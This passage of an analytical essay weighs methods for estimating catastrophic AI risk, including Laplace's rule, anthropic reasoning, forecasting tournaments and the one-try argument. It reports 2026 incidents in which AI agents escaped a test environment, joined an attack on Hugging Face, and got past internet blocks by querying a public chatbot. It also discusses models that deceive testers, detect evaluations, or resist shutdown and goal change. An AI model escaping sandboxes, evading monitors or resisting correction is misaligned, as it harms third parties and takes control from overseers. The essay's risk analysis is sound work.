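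When Olah drew his diagram, "P versus NP" suggested a problem that more money and people would hardly help solve. If AI can supply missing ideas, a problem that hard is less hopeless than it looked, and alignment might benefit too. Dearnaley suggests that AI systems could one day do millions of person-years of alignment work in a few years, while people did the planning and checking.

Alignment research is harder to check than a formal mathematical proof. A program can confirm that each step of a proof follows, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes the product of automated alignment research as an estimate of how likely it is that the next AI system is not secretly working against its developers. Producing that estimate involves several tasks that are hard to check. No program can confirm the answer, and the AI doing the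 research might itself be secretly working against its developers. AI could therefore make it much easier to find ideas for alignment, while people would still need about as much effort as before to judge them.

### Difficulty and risk

How hard alignment is and how likely it is to fail are separate questions. Apollo was a gigantic task, and it succeeded because the United States was willing to spend about $200 billion in today's money on it. Running a steamboat boiler safely was not hard by 1865, yet the *Sultana* still exploded. Martin likewise argues that if alignment is technically easy, the main dangers are misuse, reckless developers and mistakes by institutions. Hubinger accepts that developers could fail at an easy problem, which he says would be particularly embarrassing, but he doesn't expect it. Dickens does expect it, partly because a developer afraid of its rivals might not stop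 to do the easy work.

Pessimists need not think the problem is especially hard, either. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) does not claim that any of the difficulties he lists would be unsolvable if scientists had a century and could keep trying. He is pessimistic largely because he believes they will not have that long and will not be able to keep trying.

Dearnaley's figures show how much depends on time. He reports that the field grows by about 20% a year. If that continues, the total work done also grows by about 20% a year, and a field that has done a fraction f of the job will finish in

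t = ln(1/f) / ln(1.2) years

If 20% of the work on alignment is already done, the rest would take about 9 years, and if 10% is done, about 13. If alignment is as large a problem as steam safety and a third of the work is done, the rest would take 6 years. If it is as large as Apollo, the rest would take 32 years, and by then the field would need more than 600,000 people. Apollo is over a hundred times larger than steam safety, but a project of that size would take only about five times as long because a growing field does most of its work near the end.

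The field would not finish even a task the size of the steam engine if superintelligence were five years away, but in fifteen years it would finish both that and the amount of work Dearnaley expects alignment to take. He assumes superintelligence is perhaps 5 to 20 years away, and thinks the field is not on track to be ready in five. If the field grew by 50% a year instead, it would finish the work he expects in about 6 to 8 years, so money for training new researchers could reduce the risk even though the problem would be just as hard. Slower AI development would also reduce the risk.

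*Understanding how hard alignment is* proposes a measure that accounts for the deadline. It divides the time people would need to build advanced AI safely by the time they will take as things stand. If building it safely would take 9 to 13 years and developers will build it in 5, the ratio is between about 1.8 and 2.6. A ratio above 1 means somebody has to wait, but counting person-years can't show whether a company would wait while its rivals did not.

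## Estimating AI risk by counting past technologies

Counting person-years requires guessing how much alignment work remains. A simpler argument that avoids this guess is that people have invented thousands of technologies and none has ended humanity, so the next one probably won't either. Someone can make this argument, and even calculate a probability from it, without knowing how AI works.

### Laplace's rule of succession

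The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace (1749–1827) worked out how to estimate the chance of an event from how often it has happened before. If it happened in s out of n past trials, the chance that it will happen in the next one is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Laplace assumed that the event has the same unknown chance, p, in every trial, and that before the first trial every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The probability of n trials without the event is (1 − p)ⁿ, so high values of p become less plausible as n grows. The formula is the average of p, weighted by how plausible each value is after those trials. It never reaches zero, which is sensible because something that hasn't happened yet may still be possible.

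No past technology has caused human extinction, so s = 0 and the estimate is 1/(n + 2). The sizes of the first three classes below are round numbers for illustration.

| Reference class | n | Chance that the next one ends humanity |
|---|---|---|
| All notable inventions | 2,000 | 0.05% |
| Inventions that changed whole societies | 200 | 0.5% |
| Technologies that can kill very many people | 20 | 4.5% |
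| Technologies that their own developers feared might end humanity | 3 | 20% |

All four classes have the same perfect record, yet the highest estimate is 400 times the lowest. Changing Laplace's starting assumption affects the estimate much less than changing the class does. A common alternative formula, (s + ½)/(n + 1), lowers the 20% estimate to 12.5% and the 0.05% estimate to 0.025%.

The last class is also the hardest to fill. Plausible members are genetic engineering, particle colliders and the hydrogen bomb, which physicists checked for the risk of igniting the atmosphere. But few genetic engineers expected extinction, and collider physicists were mostly answering other people's fears. Without those two, only one case remains and the estimate rises to 33%. Laplace's rule starts by giving a new technology a 50% chance of killing everyone, which few people would accept, and an estimate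 from three cases mostly reflects that assumption.

The large class has a different problem. Laplace's rule treats a bicycle and a hydrogen bomb as trials with the same chance of ending humanity. It also treats the trials as independent once p is fixed, but steamboats and railroads both grew out of the steam engine, so counting all three separately overstates the amount of evidence. The low estimate also isn't very reassuring, because the same rule gives a 50% chance that at least one of the next 2,000 technologies will end humanity.

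Narayanan and Kapoor argue in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that no reference class fits extinction from AI. They suggest that the choice of past data might change an estimate of a driver's accident risk by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. People have tried to estimate AI risk from animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but none of these shows whether anyone can build a superintelligence or lose control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor use this argument against alarming estimates, but it applies equally to the reassuring 0.05%. Critics who accuse pessimists of exempting AI from every base rate would still have to say which base rate they mean, and that choice already produced two very different death rates for speedboats.

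### Could anyone have counted an extinction?

If a technology had ended humanity, nobody would be left to count it. People can therefore only ever find s = 0, which raises the suspicion of survivorship bias, the error of seeing only the cases or worlds that survived. Thomas (2024) gives an everyday example in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. A researcher seeks out ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is hardly evidence for the diet, because anyone who had died of a heart attack would not have been in the group.

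*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argued that the same error makes people underestimate the risk of catastrophes that could wipe them out. The paper is mainly about natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. In its example, a huge eruption has a 50% chance of happening over a million years, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, the volcano would erupt on 500, and people would survive on 50 of those. Of the 550 planets still inhabited, only 50, or 9%, would have an eruption in their past. The true chance of 50% is 5.5 times as high. This factor is larger for deadlier events. For events that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history supports no confident estimate.

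Other people have extended the argument to technology. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* describes and then disputes a version about the Cold War. On this version, surviving without a nuclear war is no evidence of safety, because even if 99% of possible worlds had destroyed themselves, anyone asking how safe we were would live in one that hadn't.

Thomas accepts the arithmetic but thinks it leaves out some evidence. The existence of people is itself a reason to think that deadly events are rare. Suppose there are 100 worlds where the Cold War had a 1% chance of killing everyone and 100 where it had a 90% chance. People survive on 99 of the first kind and 10 of the second, so about 91% of the surviving worlds are the safer kind. A survivor who started out unsure which kind of world they lived in should become much more confident that it was the safer kind.

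For events that might or might not be fatal, survival affects the estimate in two opposite ways. A long survival suggests that eruptions are rare, but survivors' records also tend to contain fewer eruptions than the true rate would predict. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel, so with a long enough record the observed frequency is a good estimate of the true one. He also imagines an observer on Mars, who would have survived even if humanity had died out. She and a historian on Earth know the same facts about past eruptions, so it would be strange if they had to draw different conclusions just because of where they live.

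The dispute is not fully settled. Thomas expects some philosophers to object that ordinary reasoning about chance may fail when the outcome affects how many people ever exist. He replies that nobody should have to settle such questions before estimating the bias of a coin. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, though labeled "Extremely uncertain", also rejects the 2010 argument.

Thomas has the stronger argument, but it only restores the record of surviving past technologies, and such a short record is weak evidence. If each of three feared technologies had carried a 20% chance of ending humanity, people would still have survived all three about half the time.

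Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues that selection problems of this kind are not specific to observers. A more ordinary one affects any list of technologies, because the list will mostly contain those that people kept using. If people abandon the technologies that look most dangerous, the list makes invention look safer than it is.

### What near misses add

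Suppose two pairs of nuclear-armed rivals each go 77 years without a war, about the time since the Soviet Union tested its first nuclear bomb. One pair never has a serious scare, while the other almost goes to war twenty times. Someone who counted only wars would estimate the same risk for both pairs.

A fuller version of the model by Ćirković and colleagues separates the yearly chance of a crisis from the chance that a crisis leads to full-scale nuclear war. If people start with no opinion about either chance and then survive k crises in N years, their estimates become (k + 1)/(N + 2) for the first and 1/(k + 2) for the second.

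| Crises survived in 77 years | Yearly chance of a crisis | Chance that a crisis is fatal | Yearly chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3% | 50% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 25% | 0.9% |
| 20 | 27% | 4.5% | 1.2% |

Twenty near misses only double the estimate, because surviving so many crises is also evidence that crises tend to end safely. Knowing how close each one came to war can change the estimate far more. In 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet naval officer Vasili Arkhipov opposed firing a nuclear torpedo. In 1983 another Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that a warning of American missiles was false. If a different man on duty might easily have decided otherwise, the chance that such a crisis is fatal is much higher than 4.5%, and we could not learn this just from knowing that no war followed.

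Near misses matter for estimating AI risk because nobody can observe several extinctions and calculate a rate. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) makes a similar point about smaller losses of money and life, which people can observe and which might be evidence about larger risks. The escape of agents from OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 is one such observation. How much it should change estimates of AI risk depends on how many more things would have had to go wrong for it to become a catastrophe, which nobody has a good way to measure yet.

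### Slow harms and a false alarm

Technologies can do enormous harm without threatening extinction. Leaded gasoline went on sale in 1923. Within two years, workers who made the additive had died of lead poisoning and doctors were warning about the exhaust, but a US government committee found no good grounds for a ban. Lead continued to damage children's brains at doses too low to make them visibly ill, and the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, Algeria, stopped only in 2021. The response to asbestos was also slow, partly because the cancers it causes usually appear decades after a person breathes in the fibers.

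The engineer Thomas Midgley, who had also put the lead in gasoline, helped develop chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in 1928 as a safer replacement for the poisonous gases in refrigerators. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to cut production two years later. The chemist Paul Crutzen pointed out in his Nobel lecture that if industry had happened to use bromine compounds instead, which destroy ozone far more efficiently, the world would have faced a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere by the 1970s, before anyone was ready for it.

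A list made in 1970 would have counted CFCs as safe, and some of the newer technologies on today's list may be wrongly counted as safe because their harms haven't appeared yet. The estimate also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. If a million deaths is enough, lead and asbestos probably both qualify. With n = 200 and s = 2, the rule gives 3/202, or 1.5%, three times the earlier figure. Adding cars and cigarettes would raise it further.

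Surveys about AI show the same effect. MIT FutureTech's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk and gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if present trends continue. The experts thought that reasonable precautions would bring all but five risks down to 10% or less. But $100 billion in losses was enough to count as a catastrophe, and Americans alone reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. The survey is useful for comparing kinds of harm but has little bearing on extinction.

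Recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from one organism into another, is the best-known case of a fear that did not come true. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues asked other researchers to postpone some experiments, partly because bacteria carrying genes from cancer viruses might spread among people. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the danger, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The US government issued rules in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as researchers gained experience.

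Recombinant DNA counts as one safe trial in Laplace's formula, whether the technology was never very dangerous or people kept it safe by being careful. Researchers loosened the rules and no disaster followed, so those particular experiments were probably not very dangerous. Biologists could find this out because they could start with weakened bacteria and relax one precaution at a time. But this is evidence only about the dangers people feared in 1975. Forecasters in 2022 gave engineered pathogens a 0.8% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, so the trial that began with recombinant DNA may not be over.

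### Bostrom's urn of inventions

In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, gray balls are inventions that both help and harm, and a black ball is an invention that by default destroys the civilization that makes it. People have not drawn a black ball so far, but they keep inventing things and cannot uninvent them.

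If the balls in the urn are well mixed, 2,000 draws without a black one are good evidence that black balls are rare, and Laplace's rule again gives a 0.05% chance of drawing one next. The urn analogy therefore weakens the argument from past safety only if the later balls differ from the earlier ones.

Past technologies may be the wrong reference class for AI. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) quotes Admiral William Leahy, a senior American commander, on the atomic bomb: "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives." Leahy did know about explosives, but they were the wrong reference class because the bomb relied on physics that no earlier explosive had used.

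Bostrom thinks people were lucky that nuclear weapons turned out to be hard to make. Nielsen calculates that the energy in a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000 as electricity, so bombs are expensive because the energy is hard to release. He also describes an imaginary planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and deserts of magnesium dust. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, and a long history of safe inventions would give them no reason to fear one. But once they understood enough chemistry, somebody could set a whole desert alight with a little oxygen and a spark.

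Nielsen argues that such an easy disaster could be possible even though none has happened by accident, because accidents explore the possibilities at random, while scientists use what they understand to search for powerful effects. This difference also undermines Laplace's assumption that every trial has the same chance of disaster. Suppose 1,990 ordinary inventions each carried a 0.01% chance of ending humanity, and the ten most powerful each carried 2%. People would survive all 2,000 about 67% of the time. Laplace's rule would then give a 0.05% risk for the next powerful invention, when the real risk was 2%.

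Those numbers are invented, and defenses can improve along with dangers. Bostrom's own claim, the vulnerable world hypothesis, is that if technology keeps advancing, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world becomes much better at policing individuals and coordinating states. Bostrom leaves open whether this is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Nielsen suggests comparing it with a "friendly world hypothesis" that such capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear. The record so far fits both hypotheses, because people would have survived until now under either one.

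### Forecasting tournaments

A forecaster can combine base rates with arguments about AI itself instead of relying on a single count. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about near-term events. According to Rose Hadshar, who summarized the results with the institute, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

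By Laplace's rule, 0.38% corresponds to about 261 past technologies and 3% to about 31, so someone could have used a count to justify either answer after the fact. But the main arguments Hadshar lists from the teams' written reasons are about AI itself. Forecasters who thought the risk was low argued that advanced AI might need new breakthroughs and that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, since millions of people live in remote places that an AI would have little reason to attack. They also expected people to regulate AI and keep it away from critical systems. The more worried forecasters answered that AI was advancing faster than predicted and faster than safety research. They argued that an AI might act first to prevent its own shutdown, or use up resources people need, and that it might have to succeed only once.

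Timing explains only part of the disagreement. In a follow-up survey, forecasters gave estimates on the assumption that AI able to replace human labor would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that discussion, with prizes for good arguments, didn't bring the groups together as the organizers had hoped. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a smaller study that brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptics at 0.12%. The two sides were closer over longer periods. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), even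 some skeptics saw a real chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years.

Past accuracy has not settled who is right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts on 38 tournament questions that had answers by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. For the distant questions, the tournament rewarded people for predicting what the other forecasters would say. Those who did this best tended to give lower estimates of risk, but that may only show that they knew the other superforecasters well.

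The newest forecasts concern a lower threshold, a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within about five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the answers of another panel of experts, questioned in May and June 2026. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the answers four leading AI models gave to the same kind of question in September. All the figures below are medians.

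| Who forecast a catastrophe caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models, 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The fall from 12% to 5% does not show that experts have become less worried, because the 2022 and 2026 panels were different and only 30 of the 2022 experts had answered this question. The gap between the estimates for slow and rapid progress is more informative, because the same people gave both. In the slow scenario AI remains a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the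 risk by leaving society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a smaller disaster would frighten governments into acting before a tenth of humanity had died.

The AI models' forecasts for 2050 also differed from one another, ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%. One model had matched superforecasters on the institute's regular forecasting test in July 2026, but success on questions that are resolved soon may not carry over to a question about 2100.

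Forecasts of smaller disasters are easier to check. The 2026 panel also estimated the chance that a single AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters, and panelists most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error in critical infrastructure. Such an event would help test the optimists' view that governments act on early warnings.

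## Is AI too different for past technologies to be a guide?

The forecasters who expect governments to act on early warnings assume that governments will have time. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest case for this assumption in their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change the world as much as electricity did, and as slowly, over decades. Pessimists reply that AI, unlike electricity, can make plans, and that an AI disaster might leave nobody alive to repair the damage.

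### The case for slow change

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products with it, and getting people to use those products. A laboratory can improve a method very quickly, but a hospital or factory can't reorganize as fast. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, for example, electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers.

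People adopt AI even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier studied about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and most relied on decades-old statistical methods. A sepsis tool from the hospital software company Epic shows why caution makes sense. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of sepsis cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on doctors who had already spotted the sepsis.

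Self-driving cars show the same limit on how fast a technology can develop. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, because losing a practice game does no harm. Cars also improved with practice, but this took more than two decades, since each round of driving had to go well before a company could safely try a bigger one. Companies that took more risks did worse commercially. Cruise lost its license and fell behind its more careful rival Waymo, and Uber sold its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that social media went differently. Researchers still disagree about what harm a recommendation algorithm has done, whereas a crash is easy to blame on a car, and regulators have been slow to act on social media.

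Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to misalignment. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI system whose goal is to make paperclips seizes all the world's resources to make more of them. Narayanan and Kapoor instead imagine a robot whose owner sends it to buy paperclips as quickly as possible. They argue that the owner would switch it off if it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, and that nobody would put such a system in charge of anything important.

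They therefore call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements settled the question.

### How the forecast has done so far

The forecast of slow economic change has held up well so far. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor cite the journalist Derek Thompson, who found average economic growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had looked easy to automate. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (Vinsel 2026) finds that people are adopting generative AI in such an ordinary way that it is boring. But the original essay is only twenty months old, too short a time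 to test a claim about decades, because the second year would look the same whether or not a sudden change came in the tenth.

Even critics accept much of this. *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the job market in 2035. It objects to their inference that because AI's effects will be gradual, AI resembles earlier technologies in general. The objection is sound by Bartha's test, because the slow adoption that explains why electricity took decades to raise productivity doesn't explain why electricity never escaped anyone's control.

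Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would far surpass people at relatively few real-world mental tasks, and that forecasting political events would not be one of them. By July 2026, an AI model had matched superforecasters on one test, which is consistent with the prediction. But AI has also solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics since they made the prediction, which fits it less well. They could reply that checking a proof doesn't require anything in the outside world, such as a hospital or a road, that could slow the work down. That is a good defense, but it implies that progress can be very fast in any field where AI can do the work and check it on a computer, which is partly true of AI research.

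In a July conference speech, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework is correct "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their essays, describes two case studies from August 2026 as early evidence that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

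AI companies are less relaxed. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that on November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced an experimental 14-day waiting period before it uses a new leading model in research to improve later ones. It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Narayanan still thinks the large effects will take decades because so many things have to go right before a capability becomes useful in the economy, as he says in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*.

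The claim in the 2025 essay that has held up worst is that AI's risks come mainly from deployment, not development. If that were true, slow adoption would prevent most accidents. But the OpenAI agents that hacked another company in July 2026 were still being tested, and no customer had adopted them. Narayanan and Kapoor had themselves pointed out in May that slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse, because an attacker can use a new capability without waiting for any organization to adopt it. Slow adoption also doesn't protect against an agent that escapes from a test. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience against both dangers, such as stronger cybersecurity, which limits the damage wherever an attack comes from.

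### Powerful machines that nobody understands

Pessimists often say AI is the first powerful technology whose makers don't know how it works. *Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes* (Grace, Young and Hart, 2024) sets out this argument in four steps.

1. People have so far developed technology largely by understanding how it works.
2. Developers make AI systems by repeatedly adjusting random ones toward the behavior they want, so they do not know what mechanisms the systems end up using.
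3. Systems that nobody understands are more likely to do things that nobody wanted.
4. If such systems are powerful, the results could be catastrophic.

The first step is the weakest. Grace and colleagues themselves give drugs as a counterexample, since chemists have found many by trial and error. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* adds that people have long used and improved biological products without fully understanding them. Steam engines are also a partial counterexample, since engineers built them while experts still disagreed about what made boilers burst.

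Drug companies make up for what they don't understand by testing on small groups first. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 1,000, the chance that a trial of 3,000 patients will miss the harm completely is

(1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

A company that sees no such harm can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000, even if it doesn't know how the drug works. But this holds only if later patients resemble the ones in the trial. A West German company began selling thalidomide as a safe sedative in 1957 without testing its effects on unborn children. About 10,000 babies were born with severe defects before the company withdrew it in 1961.

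People can safely use powerful drugs without understanding how they work, so the black-box argument overstates how new the situation with AI is. But this doesn't show that testing would be enough for AI. Each new model can do things the last one couldn't, so releasing it is like giving a drug to a new kind of patient. Some models, unlike drugs, can also detect that they are being tested. And thalidomide harmed only the people who took it and their children, so doctors could prevent new cases by no longer prescribing it.

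The four steps also don't show how large the risk is, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge. If an ordinary technology had a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe, and a lack of understanding made one ten times as likely, the chance would still be only one in 100,000.

Some AI developers accept that this difference is real. OpenAI wants to write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about a system's risk, before it continues any major training run. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company says it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Business Standard describes an essay in which OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argue that even a system built to follow instructions could become hard to control once people can no longer understand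 its decisions. They propose limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence.

### Systems that plan and can be copied

A boiler explosion ends once the steam escapes. An AI agent, a system that acts on its own to pursue a goal, can keep acting after something goes wrong. If one way of reaching its goal fails, it may look for another.

This changes how engineers have to think about safeguards. Suppose that each different way of attacking a barrier has a 1% chance of working, independently of the others. A fault that strikes the barrier once gets through 1% of the time. An agent that tries 100 different ways gets through with probability

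1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Engineers can multiply the failure rates of two aircraft sensors to estimate how often both will fail, because a broken sensor doesn't try to disable the other. An AI might try to disable its safeguards. Computer security experts already deal with human attackers who search for weaknesses, but those attackers are outside the system, and its builders aren't training them to become more capable.

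Copying also makes it possible for many AI systems to fail together. Suppose a company runs 1,000 machines, and each has a 1% chance of a dangerous fault. If the faults are independent, about ten machines will fail, and the chance that all of them will is practically zero. If the machines are copies of one AI model, they may all have the fault or all lack it. The average is still ten failures, but there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of 1,000. Preparing for ten failures would protect the company in the first case, but would not be enough if all 1,000 copies failed.

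*OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in the July incident, thousands of agents got out of their test environment and hundreds of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, an AI company. OpenAI shut them down once it discovered them. An operator who shuts down a faulty reactor has dealt with that reactor, but if an AI system had copied itself onto other people's computers, stopping the original would not stop the copies.

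Copying also makes repairs easier. Soviet engineers had to modify Chernobyl-type reactors one at a time, but within hours a developer can correct every copy of a model that it controls. Whether copying reduces or increases the harm from a failure therefore depends on who controls the copies.

The wider fear, as AI Impacts describes it, is that people will build AI systems that pursue goals, fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and make the systems capable enough to gain the power to achieve them. One counterargument is that corporations are also competent agents with goals of their own, and they haven't destroyed humanity. This is a useful precedent, but corporations are made of people, who can refuse orders, resign or talk to the police, and a corporation can't double its workforce within hours. Another counterargument, that nobody has shown AI systems will tend to have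 harmful goals, is harder to answer, because the ability to plan and be copied makes a system with a harmful goal more dangerous without making such a goal more likely.

### Cugnot's missing brakes

Even if AI fails in new ways, people could learn from the failures as long as they survive them. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that they would not get that chance, because "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". Michael Dickens illustrated this one-try argument with a steam engine in January 2026.

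Thomas Savery patented a steam-powered pump in 1698, and other inventors improved on it over the following decades. In 1769, after four years of work, the French engineer Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle. Earlier steam engines were stationary pumps, so they didn't need brakes. According to Dickens, Cugnot left brakes out of his vehicle too, and it allegedly hit a wall.

Dickens asks the reader to imagine having Cugnot's job in 1765, but in a world where any serious mistake is fatal. Experience with pumps would help with the boiler and the pistons but would reveal nothing about brakes. In reality, Cugnot could fix his machine, or somebody else could build a better one. Dickens argues that if the developers of a superintelligence left out something equally important, everyone would die, even if the omission would have been easy to correct.

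He describes two ways this could happen. In the first, a careful developer aligns a model that is almost powerful enough to be dangerous by finding out how it deceives its testers and training that away. The developer then builds a superintelligence with the same methods. The methods fail for reasons that small adjustments would fix, but the new model is clever enough to pass the tests that caught the old one, and it escapes before anyone makes the adjustments. In the second, the developer knows how to do the job safely but skips the work to stay ahead of a rival.

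The example of the brakes is less discouraging than Dickens suggests. In 1765, wagon drivers already used iron shoes and chains to hold back their wheels on steep hills. An engineer who thought of Cugnot's machine as a heavy wagon, and not only as a steam engine, could have foreseen the problem. Developers might likewise foresee some of a superintelligence's faults by comparing it with more than weaker AI models, such as human spies or embezzlers, though they wouldn't know whether they had thought of everything.

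Several readers of Dickens's post objected to its argument. One said that AI development is continuous, so a superintelligence would probably be a larger version of earlier systems, and developers would train many smaller ones first. This objection is strong if small changes in a design have small effects. But Cugnot's vehicle, whose boiler was similar to those of earlier engines, had new effects because it was the first engine that could collide with something. Similarly, a model could be only slightly more capable than the last one and still be the first that could escape permanently.

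Dickens thinks methods that work on weaker models probably won't work on a superintelligence, since people can't understand how something that outthinks them will think. That goes too far, because a beginner who can't predict a chess champion's next move can still predict that the champion will obey the rules and probably win. Some facts about a superintelligence may be just as predictable, but it is hard to find out which ones before relying on them.

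The same reader pointed out that a new flaw may be possible at every step without being likely. The one-try argument requires that the new system has a serious flaw, that the developers miss it, and that the system then takes control in a way nobody can reverse. Call the chance of the first p, the chance of the second given the first m, and the chance of the third given both s. The chance of catastrophe is then

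p × m × s

If all three probabilities are 20%, the chance of catastrophe is 0.8%, and if all three are 80%, it is 51%. Catastrophe is therefore more likely than not only if the three average about 79% or more. The one-try argument is about how bad a failure would be, and it gives no reason to think the probabilities are that high. Dickens's title says that "we likely still die", and he would need separate evidence about each probability to support that.

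The argument would still matter if the estimated risk were lower. Another reader agreed with Dickens that the present approach is unacceptably risky, but thought this was very different from the risk being above 50%. No regulator would certify an airplane with a 0.8% chance of crashing on its first flight with passengers. Dickens puts the chance of extinction from misalignment at about 10% even if alignment is easy and the methods carry over to superintelligence, though he calls this an off-the-cuff estimate.

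The third number, s, deserves more attention than it gets. A failed escape attempt would warn people and give them another try. They would get that second try unless the first system to make a serious attempt were strong enough to succeed. That could happen if weaker systems don't have escape as a goal, or if they have it but wait. It is much less likely if weak systems try early and clumsily.

Another reader hoped that an imperfectly aligned model might want to become better aligned and help its developers remove its bad habits. A commenter answered that such a model would improve itself toward whatever goal it already had. If that goal was close to human flourishing but not the same, the model would get better at pursuing the wrong goal and would resist attempts to change it. So this hope also depends on the developers getting something right before the system becomes too powerful to correct.

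### OpenAI's eleven-day pause

The incidents of 2026 show developers learning from systems that misbehaved early. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused training for two weeks in late July, and on August 18 it announced better security and monitoring. But another agent got around the restrictions on September 20, only 33 days later.

Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the agent was doing a research task in an environment without live internet access. When its search tool returned nothing useful, it tried other routes, was blocked, and then found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. A human reviewer acknowledged an alert, but the training run did not stop automatically, as OpenAI had expected it to, and staff took about two and a half hours to stop it by hand. OpenAI gave up training that model,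 even though its training already correctly penalized such behavior. The company also halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

The pause led to new rules. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that after July OpenAI kept a few internet connections for uses such as logging and authentication. It then had AI agents attack these connections, and the agents found weaknesses in almost every one. OpenAI now trains its leading models with no live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that teams of its strongest models continually try to break out, so that staff can find the gaps first. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before its public release. A central control can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of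 an order.

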